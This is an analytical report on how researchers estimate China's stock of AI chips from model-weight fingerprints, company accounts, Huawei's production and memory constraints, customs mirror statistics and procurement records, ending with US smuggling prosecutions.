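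### How many chips the runs needed

The layout identifies a type of chip but not how many were used. Unemployment Labs estimated cluster sizes from training compute, assuming 35% utilisation and runs of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash.

| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Most Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
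| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

According to Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*, DeepSeek disclosed its token counts, and Unemployment Labs estimated those for the other models. The run lengths and utilisation are assumptions for every model, as is the claim that each company trained on the kind of chip that generated the starting values.

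The estimated chip count also depends on the number format. If a Blackwell chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s and reaches 35% of its 16-bit peak, V4-Pro would have needed about 2,200 chips for two months or 1,400 for three. If it reaches 35% of its 8-bit peak, V4-Pro would have needed half as many. The published best estimate for V4-Pro is therefore towards the high end of what its own assumptions imply, though its range easily covers the lower figures.

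Antipov gives higher figures from the same investigation: about 4,500 chips for K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and 12,000 for all five runs, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000 for the total. The best estimates in the table total 6,600 to 9,250. A gap of that size is unsurprising given the assumptions, and DePue has little confidence in the numbers.

DePue estimates that the largest cluster cost $150 million to $200 million and that all five together cost more than half a billion dollars. These figures assume about $70,000 per chip, a price derived from press reports of a large order for ByteDance's use in Malaysia. DePue also suggests that the companies have probably spent billions on export-controlled chips in total, but this is a guess because it includes experiments and other uses that leave no trace in the weights.

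The best estimates for these clusters total roughly 16,000 to 23,000 H100e, or 1% to 3% of the national capacity that Chinese officials reported for the end of 2025, depending on which number format the officials meant. The weights can show that a company had access to Blackwell chips, but they are almost no help in counting how many reached China.

### From starting values to training

DePue's public claims have been stronger than the report's. In a post on X, quoted in PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), DePue announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that the companies had built their newest models on Blackwell. The report says that the traces identify how the weights were created, and that this supports "without proving" the inference that the models were trained on Blackwell.

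A company can generate a model's starting values on one machine and train it on another, and can move later training to different hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that a team led by Huawei post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips, updating every parameter. The resulting models could still carry traces of the chips that produced their starting values, which would lead an analyst unaware of Huawei's work to attribute the models to those chips.

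For pre-training, though, the simplest explanation is that the same cluster generated the starting values and trained the model. Engineers normally generate the starting values when they launch a run, on the chips they are about to use. The 24 known models support this. Developers usually disclose the hardware they trained on, while DePue's method detects the hardware that generated the starting values, so if companies often used different chip generations for the two, the method's results should have differed from the disclosures for some of the 24. Those developers had no need to hide their hardware, so they may not be typical, but a Chinese company trying to hide its use of Blackwell would be unlikely to generate its starting values on Blackwell and then train on something else. It is more plausible that a company started a run on a few Blackwell chips and later moved it to a larger cluster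 of older ones, or used both together.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The 152-core layout that DePue found in K3's weights four months later fits this accusation, but it would fit a GB200 equally well. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment on the accusation.

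Released weights don't show where the training chips were located. In the case of K3, the US government says Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. A purchased server in China and a rented one in Thailand would leave the same trace in the weights. No one has reported a US licence for exporting these chips to China, so Blackwell chips inside the country would point to a breach of the export rules. Renting them abroad could have been lawful, particularly before the November 2026 rule on remote access. An analyst therefore can't establish from the weights alone that anyone broke the law, or determine whether to count the chips in China's domestic stock or its rented compute.

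### Erasing the trace

Now that the method is public, developers can avoid leaving this evidence in new models. They could generate the starting values on an ordinary processor, where the layout would not depend on the AI chip's cores, or pick a seed at random from the full range. A long random seed might not protect them permanently. *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) reports practical, low-cost attacks on Philox, and an attack that recovered the seed from surviving values would avoid the need to search trillions of seeds.

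A company could also forge the trace by programming a Blackwell chip to fill the positions as a 132-core Hopper chip would. The AMD test shows that one maker's chip can reproduce another's layout. Future matches with Hopper will therefore be less reliable than those from before November 2026.

The traces are harder to remove from finished models. A developer can overwrite the rows for unused tokens before release, but that leaves the fainter traces spread across the trained parameters. The developer can't change weights that people have already downloaded. Since a large run takes months, some models already in training when DePue published will probably still carry the trace when released.

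DeepSeek may not have known that the trace existed. In February 2026 a senior US official predicted that the company would remove technical indicators of American chips from its next model, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). DeepSeek released V4 two months later with hundreds of rows of starting values intact.

Companies can also stop releasing weights. That would end this kind of analysis for their new models and deprive outsiders of the parameter counts they need to estimate training compute.

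## Chips bought legally and chips made in China

Sellers' accounts give a better count of chips than model weights do. Nvidia and AMD made nearly all the AI chips that China has legally imported. Both report their revenue every quarter, so analysts can estimate how many chips they sold by dividing revenue by price. Some Chinese chipmakers also publish usable accounts, but Huawei, the largest, is not a listed company, and analysts estimate its output mainly from its supplies of silicon and memory.

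### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data-centre computing and subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what executives said on earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

The H20 is a convenient example because Nvidia designed it for China. From February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from data-centre computing, and about 13% of its revenue came from China. If the same share applied to data-centre computing and all of it was for H20s, Nvidia sold about $13.3 billion worth. Epoch AI assumes a price of $10,000 to $15,000 for that period. At the middle value of about $12,200, Nvidia sold 1.09 million chips. In the spring of 2025, it sold another $4.6 billion worth at about $11,400 each, or about 400,000 chips. This simplified calculation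 gives a total of 1.49 million, close to the 1,495,352 that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI's data.

The estimate is less precise than a seven-digit figure implies. The same revenue would correspond to 1.24 million H20s at the highest prices in Epoch AI's ranges and 1.79 million at the lowest.

In H100e, 1.5 million H20s come to about 224,000, but measured by memory speed they equal about 1.8 million H100s. This eightfold difference is far larger than any plausible error in the price.

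Epoch AI checks its model against a late 2025 statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips by that October. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which supports the method, but Huang's figures exclude China, so they can't confirm the H20 count. Analysts quoted by Reuters in early 2025 estimated that Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion. This agrees with the calculation above, though the analysts may have used the same accounts.

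### Lawful imports before the H200

ChinaTalk applies Epoch AI's data to each of the main chips that China could lawfully buy.

| Chip | Seller | Units | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| MI250X | AMD | 3,000 | 0.19 | 600 |
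| MI308X | AMD | 32,500 | 0.66 | 21,500 |

The total is just over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. ChinaTalk attributes most of that uncertainty to the A100. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for Chinese buyers, but it sold the same A100 worldwide, so analysts have to guess how many went to China.

AMD's figures are less certain than Nvidia's because AMD does not regularly report its AI chips separately from its ordinary server processors. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped the MI308X, its chip for China, in high volume before the licence requirement of April 2025. If AMD had shipped no MI308Xs, the total would fall by less than 5%.

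### Chinese chipmakers' accounts

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed in Shanghai, publishes enough for a similar calculation. According to its annual report, it sold 117,436 units in 2025, including cheap chips for small devices. Epoch AI estimates that these sold for about 471 yuan each in 2024. At that price, their 2025 revenue of 3.39 million yuan would mean Cambricon sold about 7,200 of them, leaving about 110,000 units of the Siyuan 590, its main AI chip.

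Dividing Cambricon's data-centre revenue by 110,000 chips gives an average price of about 58,800 yuan, or $8,500. Press reports in September 2025 put the market price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, so the result is plausible if large customers got discounts. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is about 25,000 Siyuan 590s. It is based on Cambricon's production figures, which cover all its products, but other analysts reached nearly the same number.

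Epoch AI's figures for the two years add up to about 135,000 Cambricon chips, while ChinaTalk's figure is 170,000. ChinaTalk doesn't explain how it got the higher figure, which may include older models or later sales. The difference equals only about 9,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk's domestic count looks like this:

| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
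| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 |
| Total | 2.4 million | 904,000 |

Some of the smaller companies' counts stop in mid-2025, so they miss later sales. ChinaTalk expects share offerings to reveal more about several chipmakers' revenue and shipments, because a company must publish a prospectus describing its business before selling shares to the public.

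ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the domestic total is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, so it considers its estimate more likely to be much too high than much too low. One reason is that Huawei's chips may perform worse than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, compared with 77% on paper. Counting each 910C as 0.6 H100e would lower the total by about 109,000 H100e.

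### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic total. Estimating its output involves working through each manufacturing step. A chipmaker prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report yields below 50% at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC for the same generation of technology. Huawei's 910B chip needs one working die for its calculations, and the 910C needs two. A packaging plant then joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and some more chips are lost at this step.

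The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits how many chips Huawei can finish, according to Epoch AI's study of the company. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only beginning to produce it in quantity. But Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the restriction took effect.

Epoch AI uses this stockpile to estimate how many more 910Cs Huawei could make in 2026:

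1. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks. At 16 gigabytes (GB) each, that is about 166 million GB.
2. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used some of this memory in about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. If packaging succeeded 80% of the time, those chips took about 122 million GB.
3. The remaining 45 million GB, at the same packaging yield, would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

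The result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stockpile. If Huawei got 70%, it had enough memory left for only 150,000 chips, and if it got 90%, it had enough for 410,000. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory for part of its 2025 production and so saved some of the stockpile. It infers the smuggling from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls that estimate highly speculative.

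For 2026 as a whole, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, worth 880,000 H100e:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips are 950PRs, which the HBM shortage does not affect. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a user, when the model reads the prompt and memory speed matters less. Chinese HBM supports only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips, and that estimate depends on two assumptions about timing. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate only at the end of the year, and that a wafer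 takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Without those assumptions, the estimate would be about four times as high.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it would produce the equivalent of around 1 million H100s a year by 2028, not much more than it makes now.

The same shortage casts doubt on other companies' plans. According to Bloomberg, Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its two most advanced models. Epoch AI assumes Huawei takes 75% of CXMT's HBM this year, and by its figures the remaining quarter would be enough for only about 85,000 Siyuan 590s. To reach its target, Cambricon would need a lot of stockpiled or smuggled memory, or a larger share of CXMT's output.

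### Why estimates of Huawei's production differ

Estimates of how many AI chips China would make in 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 that year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire compares this with higher figures from people familiar with Huawei's plans and with a SemiAnalysis forecast that distinguishes dies from finished chips. Epoch AI cites another SemiAnalysis forecast and one from the investment research firm Bernstein.

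| Source | Estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 chips |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | 200,000–300,000 finished chips; up to 1.5 million dies |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 chips |
| McGuire | 400,000 chips in the median case; 800,000 in the high case |
| Bernstein | 700,000 chips |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI | 805,000 chips |

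The two SemiAnalysis forecasts seem to be based on about the same number of dies and to differ on whether Huawei had enough memory to finish the chips. The higher forecast is for 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, which together contain 1.46 million dies, compared with 1.5 million in the lower one.

Foreign parts probably explain much of the rest. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Despite the export controls, TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei according to Blablová and Rahman, or nearly 3 million according to McGuire. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. If so, 200,000 could be a fair estimate of how many chips Chinese factories can make without foreign parts, and 800,000 a fair estimate of how many Huawei added to China's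 stock.

The higher figure is more convincing as a count of the stock, because the teardown shows Huawei using foreign parts and the stockpile held enough memory for that many chips. But Epoch AI says it relies mainly on SemiAnalysis for the 910C, and ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's figures, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's 910B production in 2024 has also doubled, from the 200,000 that Blablová and Rahman used in July 2025 to 400,000 now.

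If Huawei made only 200,000 chips in 2025 and all of them were 910Cs, ChinaTalk's domestic total would fall from 904,000 to about 530,000 H100e, just below the bottom of its 90% interval.

### H200 sales in 2026

ChinaTalk's count of lawful imports leaves out the H200, because no sales had been confirmed. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). These sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter.

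Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold. At Epoch AI's 2025 price range of $22,000 to $30,000 for the H100 and H200, the revenue would represent 80,000 to 109,000 H200s, each counted as one H100e. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. If all ten buyers got that many, the total would be 100,000, which is within the range estimated from revenue.

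By then, China's own government was limiting the trade. In July, The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people familiar with the matter.

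That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same prices, 600,000 H200s would cost $13 billion to $18 billion, several times what Nvidia reported selling to China in the quarter. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of them, or Nvidia may have recorded the sales in another quarter or under another country. The two sources may also be wrong about the number. 600,000 H200s would add more H100e to the national total than all the lawful imports in ChinaTalk's count.

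On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Huang resigned the week before, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not say why or for how long. Her statement is stronger evidence of a halt than Nvidia's forecast of no data-centre compute revenue from China, because in August Nvidia had also assumed none for the quarter in which it sold $2.4 billion worth.

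### Forecasts for 2026

When McGuire wrote in December 2025, the possible scale of H200 exports was the largest unknown in any forecast for 2026. McGuire concluded that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s that year, they would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The 3 million figure was a scenario, not a prediction, and the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter to October come to about 3% or 4% of it.

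Huawei's output looks closer to what forecasters expected. McGuire's median case for 2026 is 1 million chips and the high case is 2 million. Epoch AI's figure is 1.5 million, which is also what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. No one has published a count for the full year, and Huawei did not plan to release the 950DT until the fourth quarter, so the final number could still fall short. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei will have added almost as much computing power in one year as ChinaTalk counted for all Chinese chipmakers up to then.

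A weaker Nvidia product could add more compute than the H200. In October 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion. If the card needs no export licence, its total processing performance must be below 4,800, which makes it equal to at most 0.3 H100e. Three million of them could provide as much as 900,000 H100e, about the same as ChinaTalk's whole domestic total. These are only orders, though, and Nvidia's earlier orders from China have sometimes led to few sales. After Washington promised H20 licences in July 2025, large orders never materialised, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call.

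## Customs data and procurement records

A chip seller's accounts do not show where the chips went after the first sale. Customs records can, because a server imported into China crosses at least one border, where someone is supposed to declare it. Chinese public bodies also publish notices when they buy equipment. Analysts have found restricted chips in both kinds of record, but neither was designed to count them.

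### No code for AI chips

Traders declare each product under a code from the Harmonized System, a list of goods that nearly all countries use. The first six digits mean the same thing in all of them, and each country can add more. Most international trade data stop at six digits, and no six-digit code covers AI chips alone. The code for processors, for example, includes both AI chips and ordinary processors, as de Soyres, Haag and colleagues explain in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), a note by economists at the US Federal Reserve.

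The United States has a ten-digit code for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. But imports under that code are far smaller than TSMC's output for Nvidia would imply. The economists think this is probably because many GPUs arrive inside graphics cards or servers, and the importer declares the larger product. American trade data seem to undercount chip imports in general. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chip production, yet the country reports only 3% of world chip imports.

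Analysts therefore track the machines and parts that contain AI chips. De Soyres and colleagues add up three codes:

| Code | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | A complete Nvidia DGX server |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | The board that holds a server's AI chips |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Graphics cards |

World trade under these codes totaled $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. That total includes many products unrelated to AI and misses AI hardware declared under other codes.

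Adding the codes together also avoids false alarms. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan reported about $13 billion of trade with each other under the three codes combined. The United States put most of it under the first code, while Taiwan put more under the other two. Anyone who compared only the first code would have found a large discrepancy and might have suspected smuggling.

### Unit values and sudden changes

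Customs declarations usually give the quantity and value of goods. The value per unit helps distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, because a basic server costs thousands of dollars and one with eight AI chips costs hundreds of thousands.

The value of a seized shipment can suggest which chips it contains, as two seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport show. In June 2026, Malaysian officials announced that they had seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). That is about $180,000 per server, roughly the price of eight H100s or H200s at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for 2025. In October, officials intercepted 30 more servers worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is about $407,000 per server,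 or $51,000 per chip if each server held eight, which suggests Blackwell chips. Neither report names the chips, so both identifications are inferred only from price.

The method fails when the declaration is false. The shippers declared the June servers as "computer components" and the October ones as electric components. In the trade statistics, the June servers would have counted at best as parts, and the October servers would probably not have appeared under any of the three codes. Customs officers identified the goods by inspecting them.

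Sudden changes in trade are another signal. According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. The article's source for these figures is a post on X about Taiwanese government data. It also puts the March 2025 exports at $2.4 billion, over a quarter more than the Tom's Hardware figure, although both outlets cite the same Taiwanese agency. One of them may have included an extra customs code.

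Malaysia was buying far more servers than before, and there were lawful reasons for the increase. Technology companies were building data centres there, and buyers were rushing to get chips before a US rule limiting exports to most countries was due to take effect in May 2025. A surge in imports raises the maximum number of servers that smugglers could have sent on from Malaysia, but it is poor evidence of how many they did send.

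Changes in trade are easier to interpret when their cause is known. De Soyres and colleagues found that China's imports under the three codes jumped in early 2025 and fell in the second quarter, when the United States began requiring a licence for the H20. Server codes are crude, but they respond to large changes in the supply of AI chips.

### The Malaysia gap

The exporting and importing countries each keep their own records of most trade. Economists call these mirror statistics and look for discrepancies between them. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, compares Malaysian and Chinese records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

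Smuggling could make China's recorded chip imports from Malaysia exceed Malaysia's recorded exports to China. The exporter has to deceive Malaysian officials, or at least avoid their attention, because the sale breaks US rules. Since July 2025, the exporter has also needed a Malaysian permit and has had to give the government 30 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). The buyer in China has less reason to lie to customs, because the rules against the sale are American.

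Mirror statistics also disagree for innocent reasons, some of them too small to matter here. One is that countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports. For machines this expensive, the difference should be a few per cent, and even 10% would raise Malaysia's figure only from $0.6 billion to $0.66 billion.

Shipping delays also explain little of the gap. A server that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would appear only in China's figures for the period, and one that left at the end of 2025 might appear only in Malaysia's. But China's imports averaged about $160 million a month, so delays would have to shift 20 months of trade to account for the whole gap.

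The rules on country of origin are a more serious problem. Countries generally attribute an import to the place where the goods were made, and an export to its last known destination. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells it on to a company in Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia, so their figures for trade with each other don't match even though both reported correctly.

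Malaysia has the factories for this to happen on a large scale. TrendForce (2025), citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor state in 2023. The American company Super Micro began shipping from new facilities there at the end of 2024 and could make up to 5,000 racks a month. These factories could lawfully ship ordinary servers to China and, until April 2025, servers containing H20s.

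The same rules complicate the simplest smuggling explanation, because China should have recorded Taiwanese servers that smugglers merely moved through Malaysia as imports from Taiwan. The $3.8 billion should therefore consist of servers assembled in Malaysia, plus any whose importers gave the wrong origin.

Re-exports, goods that a country imports and then sends on largely unchanged, cause a further mismatch. Countries normally count them as exports but leave out goods that are only in transit. A server that passes through an airport's free trade zone may therefore never appear in Malaysia's trade statistics. Such a shipment can be legal, but both 2026 seizures involved servers on their way through Malaysia to another Asian country. Customs officials linked the two seizures to a single syndicate, which they believe was behind five attempted smuggling operations.

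Differences in valuation and timing together would probably still leave about $3 billion of the gap unexplained. Sales through Hong Kong or Singapore could explain much more of it. An analyst can test that by checking whether Malaysia's server exports to those places, and their own re-exports to China, are large enough. Smuggling is still a credible explanation for a good part of the gap, given what Malaysian customs has caught, but the two national totals can't show how much. Smuggling through Malaysia could also exceed the gap, because a shipment disguised in both countries' records leaves no discrepancy.

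Even if smuggled chips made up the whole $3.2 billion difference, they would be a minority of the chips Epoch AI thinks were smuggled to China. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy 107,000 to 145,000 H200s, ignoring the cost of the rest of the server. Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled to China through 2025 is 660,000 H100 equivalents.

The Malaysian government may be able to narrow this down, because officials can look up the individual declarations behind the published totals and ask exporters where the servers went. In November 2026 a deputy minister said Malaysia would work with customs and enforcement agencies to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

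### The AI Chip Imports explorer

Customs records can also help to estimate each country's share of the world's AI compute. On 27 October 2026 Epoch AI released its AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. The production data are essential for China because customs records don't include chips that stay in the country, such as a Huawei chip made in Shanghai and installed in Beijing. In the explorer, China's share since 2022 is about 10%, including domestically made chips, and the US share is 72%.

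Estimates based on customs data have to avoid counting the same chip twice. Mexico imports a lot of AI hardware from Taiwan and assembles it into servers mainly for American customers, so the same chips can appear in both Mexican and US imports. Hong Kong and mainland China report their trade separately, so a chip that goes from Taiwan to Shenzhen through Hong Kong can also appear twice in world totals. Analysts need to subtract the chips each country sends on, but smugglers try to hide those shipments. If chips leave Malaysia without an export record, this method counts them as still there.

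Customs records also measure money, and the compute a dollar buys depends on the chip. At 2024 prices, $1 billion buys roughly 12,000 H100e in H20s, or between 33,000 and 45,000 H100e in H200s. China bought mostly H20s in 2024, so its share of spending on AI chips would overstate its share of compute unless adjusted for chip type.

Counting smuggled chips could noticeably raise China's 10% share but would still leave it far below that of the United States. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute in China. If the explorer missed all of them, China's true share would be about 15%. Customs records probably catch some of these chips, as the Malaysia gap suggests, so the error should be smaller.

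### Individual shipments

National totals omit the descriptions that traders write on their declarations, but commercial databases sell some countries' records shipment by shipment. Searching these records can reveal shipments openly labelled with the names of restricted chips. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, found that a Malaysian logistics company had sent two such consignments towards Chengdu in February and March 2025. One was labelled "A100 GPU baseboard". The other was labelled as a "GeForce" H100, which does not exist, because GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards. That consignment might have held an H100, a gaming card or something else, so a description can be weak evidence of what was shipped.

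C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is about the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS also examined the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware.

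The 50 shipments show that traders used these routes repeatedly, but they are almost useless for estimating how much went through. Malaysia's two seizures in 2026 were worth about $25 million, nearly twice as much as everything C4ADS found in three years of records. The gap between the Malaysian and Chinese statistics is about 240 times as large. A search for chip names finds only exporters who wrote the names down, and large smugglers have the most reason to leave them out.

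Advertisements have the opposite weakness, because a seller can offer goods it doesn't have. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes a Chinese reseller that advertised 80 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in October 2026. The reseller said the servers were in Malaysia and that it planned to send them through Hong Kong to Russia or elsewhere. At the unit value of the servers seized that month, they would be worth about $33 million, more than all 50 shipments together, but the advertisement doesn't show that they existed.

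### Chinese tenders and building projects

Chinese universities and research institutes publish tenders (invitations to bid for a contract) and often announce the winner and price afterwards. C4ADS used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that such institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips through uncredentialed companies, as part of contracts worth millions of dollars. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

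The average price was about $30,000 per chip, close to the open-market price of an H100 or H200. If most of the 56 chips were of that kind, the universities paid little extra for buying them illicitly, which would suggest that small numbers were not hard to get. However, a mix of older and newer chips could produce the same average.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it covered only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. The records don't show what share of restricted chips is named, so a national figure scaled up from the 56 would depend almost entirely on a guess. Chinese institutions would have bought about 560 restricted chips in that period if one in ten is named, and 56,000 if one in a thousand is.

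Tender records also miss the buyers that matter most for training, because private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot can buy servers without publishing a tender. The 56 chips would be only a few per cent of the cluster that Unemployment Labs thinks DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Tender records are therefore much more useful for identifying which public institutions have restricted chips than for measuring China's capacity to train large models.

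Records of building projects cover more of the country's capacity but contain less information about the chips. In 2025 the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, surveyed more than 250 planned or completed Chinese data centres. Other researchers can use such a list to decide where to look, but to estimate the number of chips they also need to know how large each site is and whether it has been filled. At an average of 1,000 chips per site, 250 data centres would hold 250,000 chips, and at 10,000 they would hold 2.5 million. Planned sites hold no chips yet, and some may never open.

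It is unclear whether Chinese tender records are becoming harder to access. C4ADS still found restricted chips by name in records running to January 2026, so the authorities had not completely cut off access to the evidence by then. Buyers can also make the records less useful by describing a purchase as a "computing platform" and leaving out the type of chip. If fewer restricted chips appear in tenders, universities could therefore be buying fewer of them or just being more careful about what they publish.

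## Estimating how many chips are smuggled

Customs forms and tender notices reveal traders who wrote down what they were selling, but more careful smugglers are discovered only when an investigator or journalist follows their shipments. To estimate a national total, analysts start with a list of known cases and then estimate how much smuggling has gone undetected. The list mixes press reports, criminal charges and guilty pleas, which deserve different weight. A charge sets out what prosecutors think they can prove, while a guilty plea is an admission in court that leads to a conviction without a trial.

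### The prosecutions

The largest case involves Super Micro, the American server maker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The buyer, which the indictment calls Company-1, allegedly used a logistics firm to repack the servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

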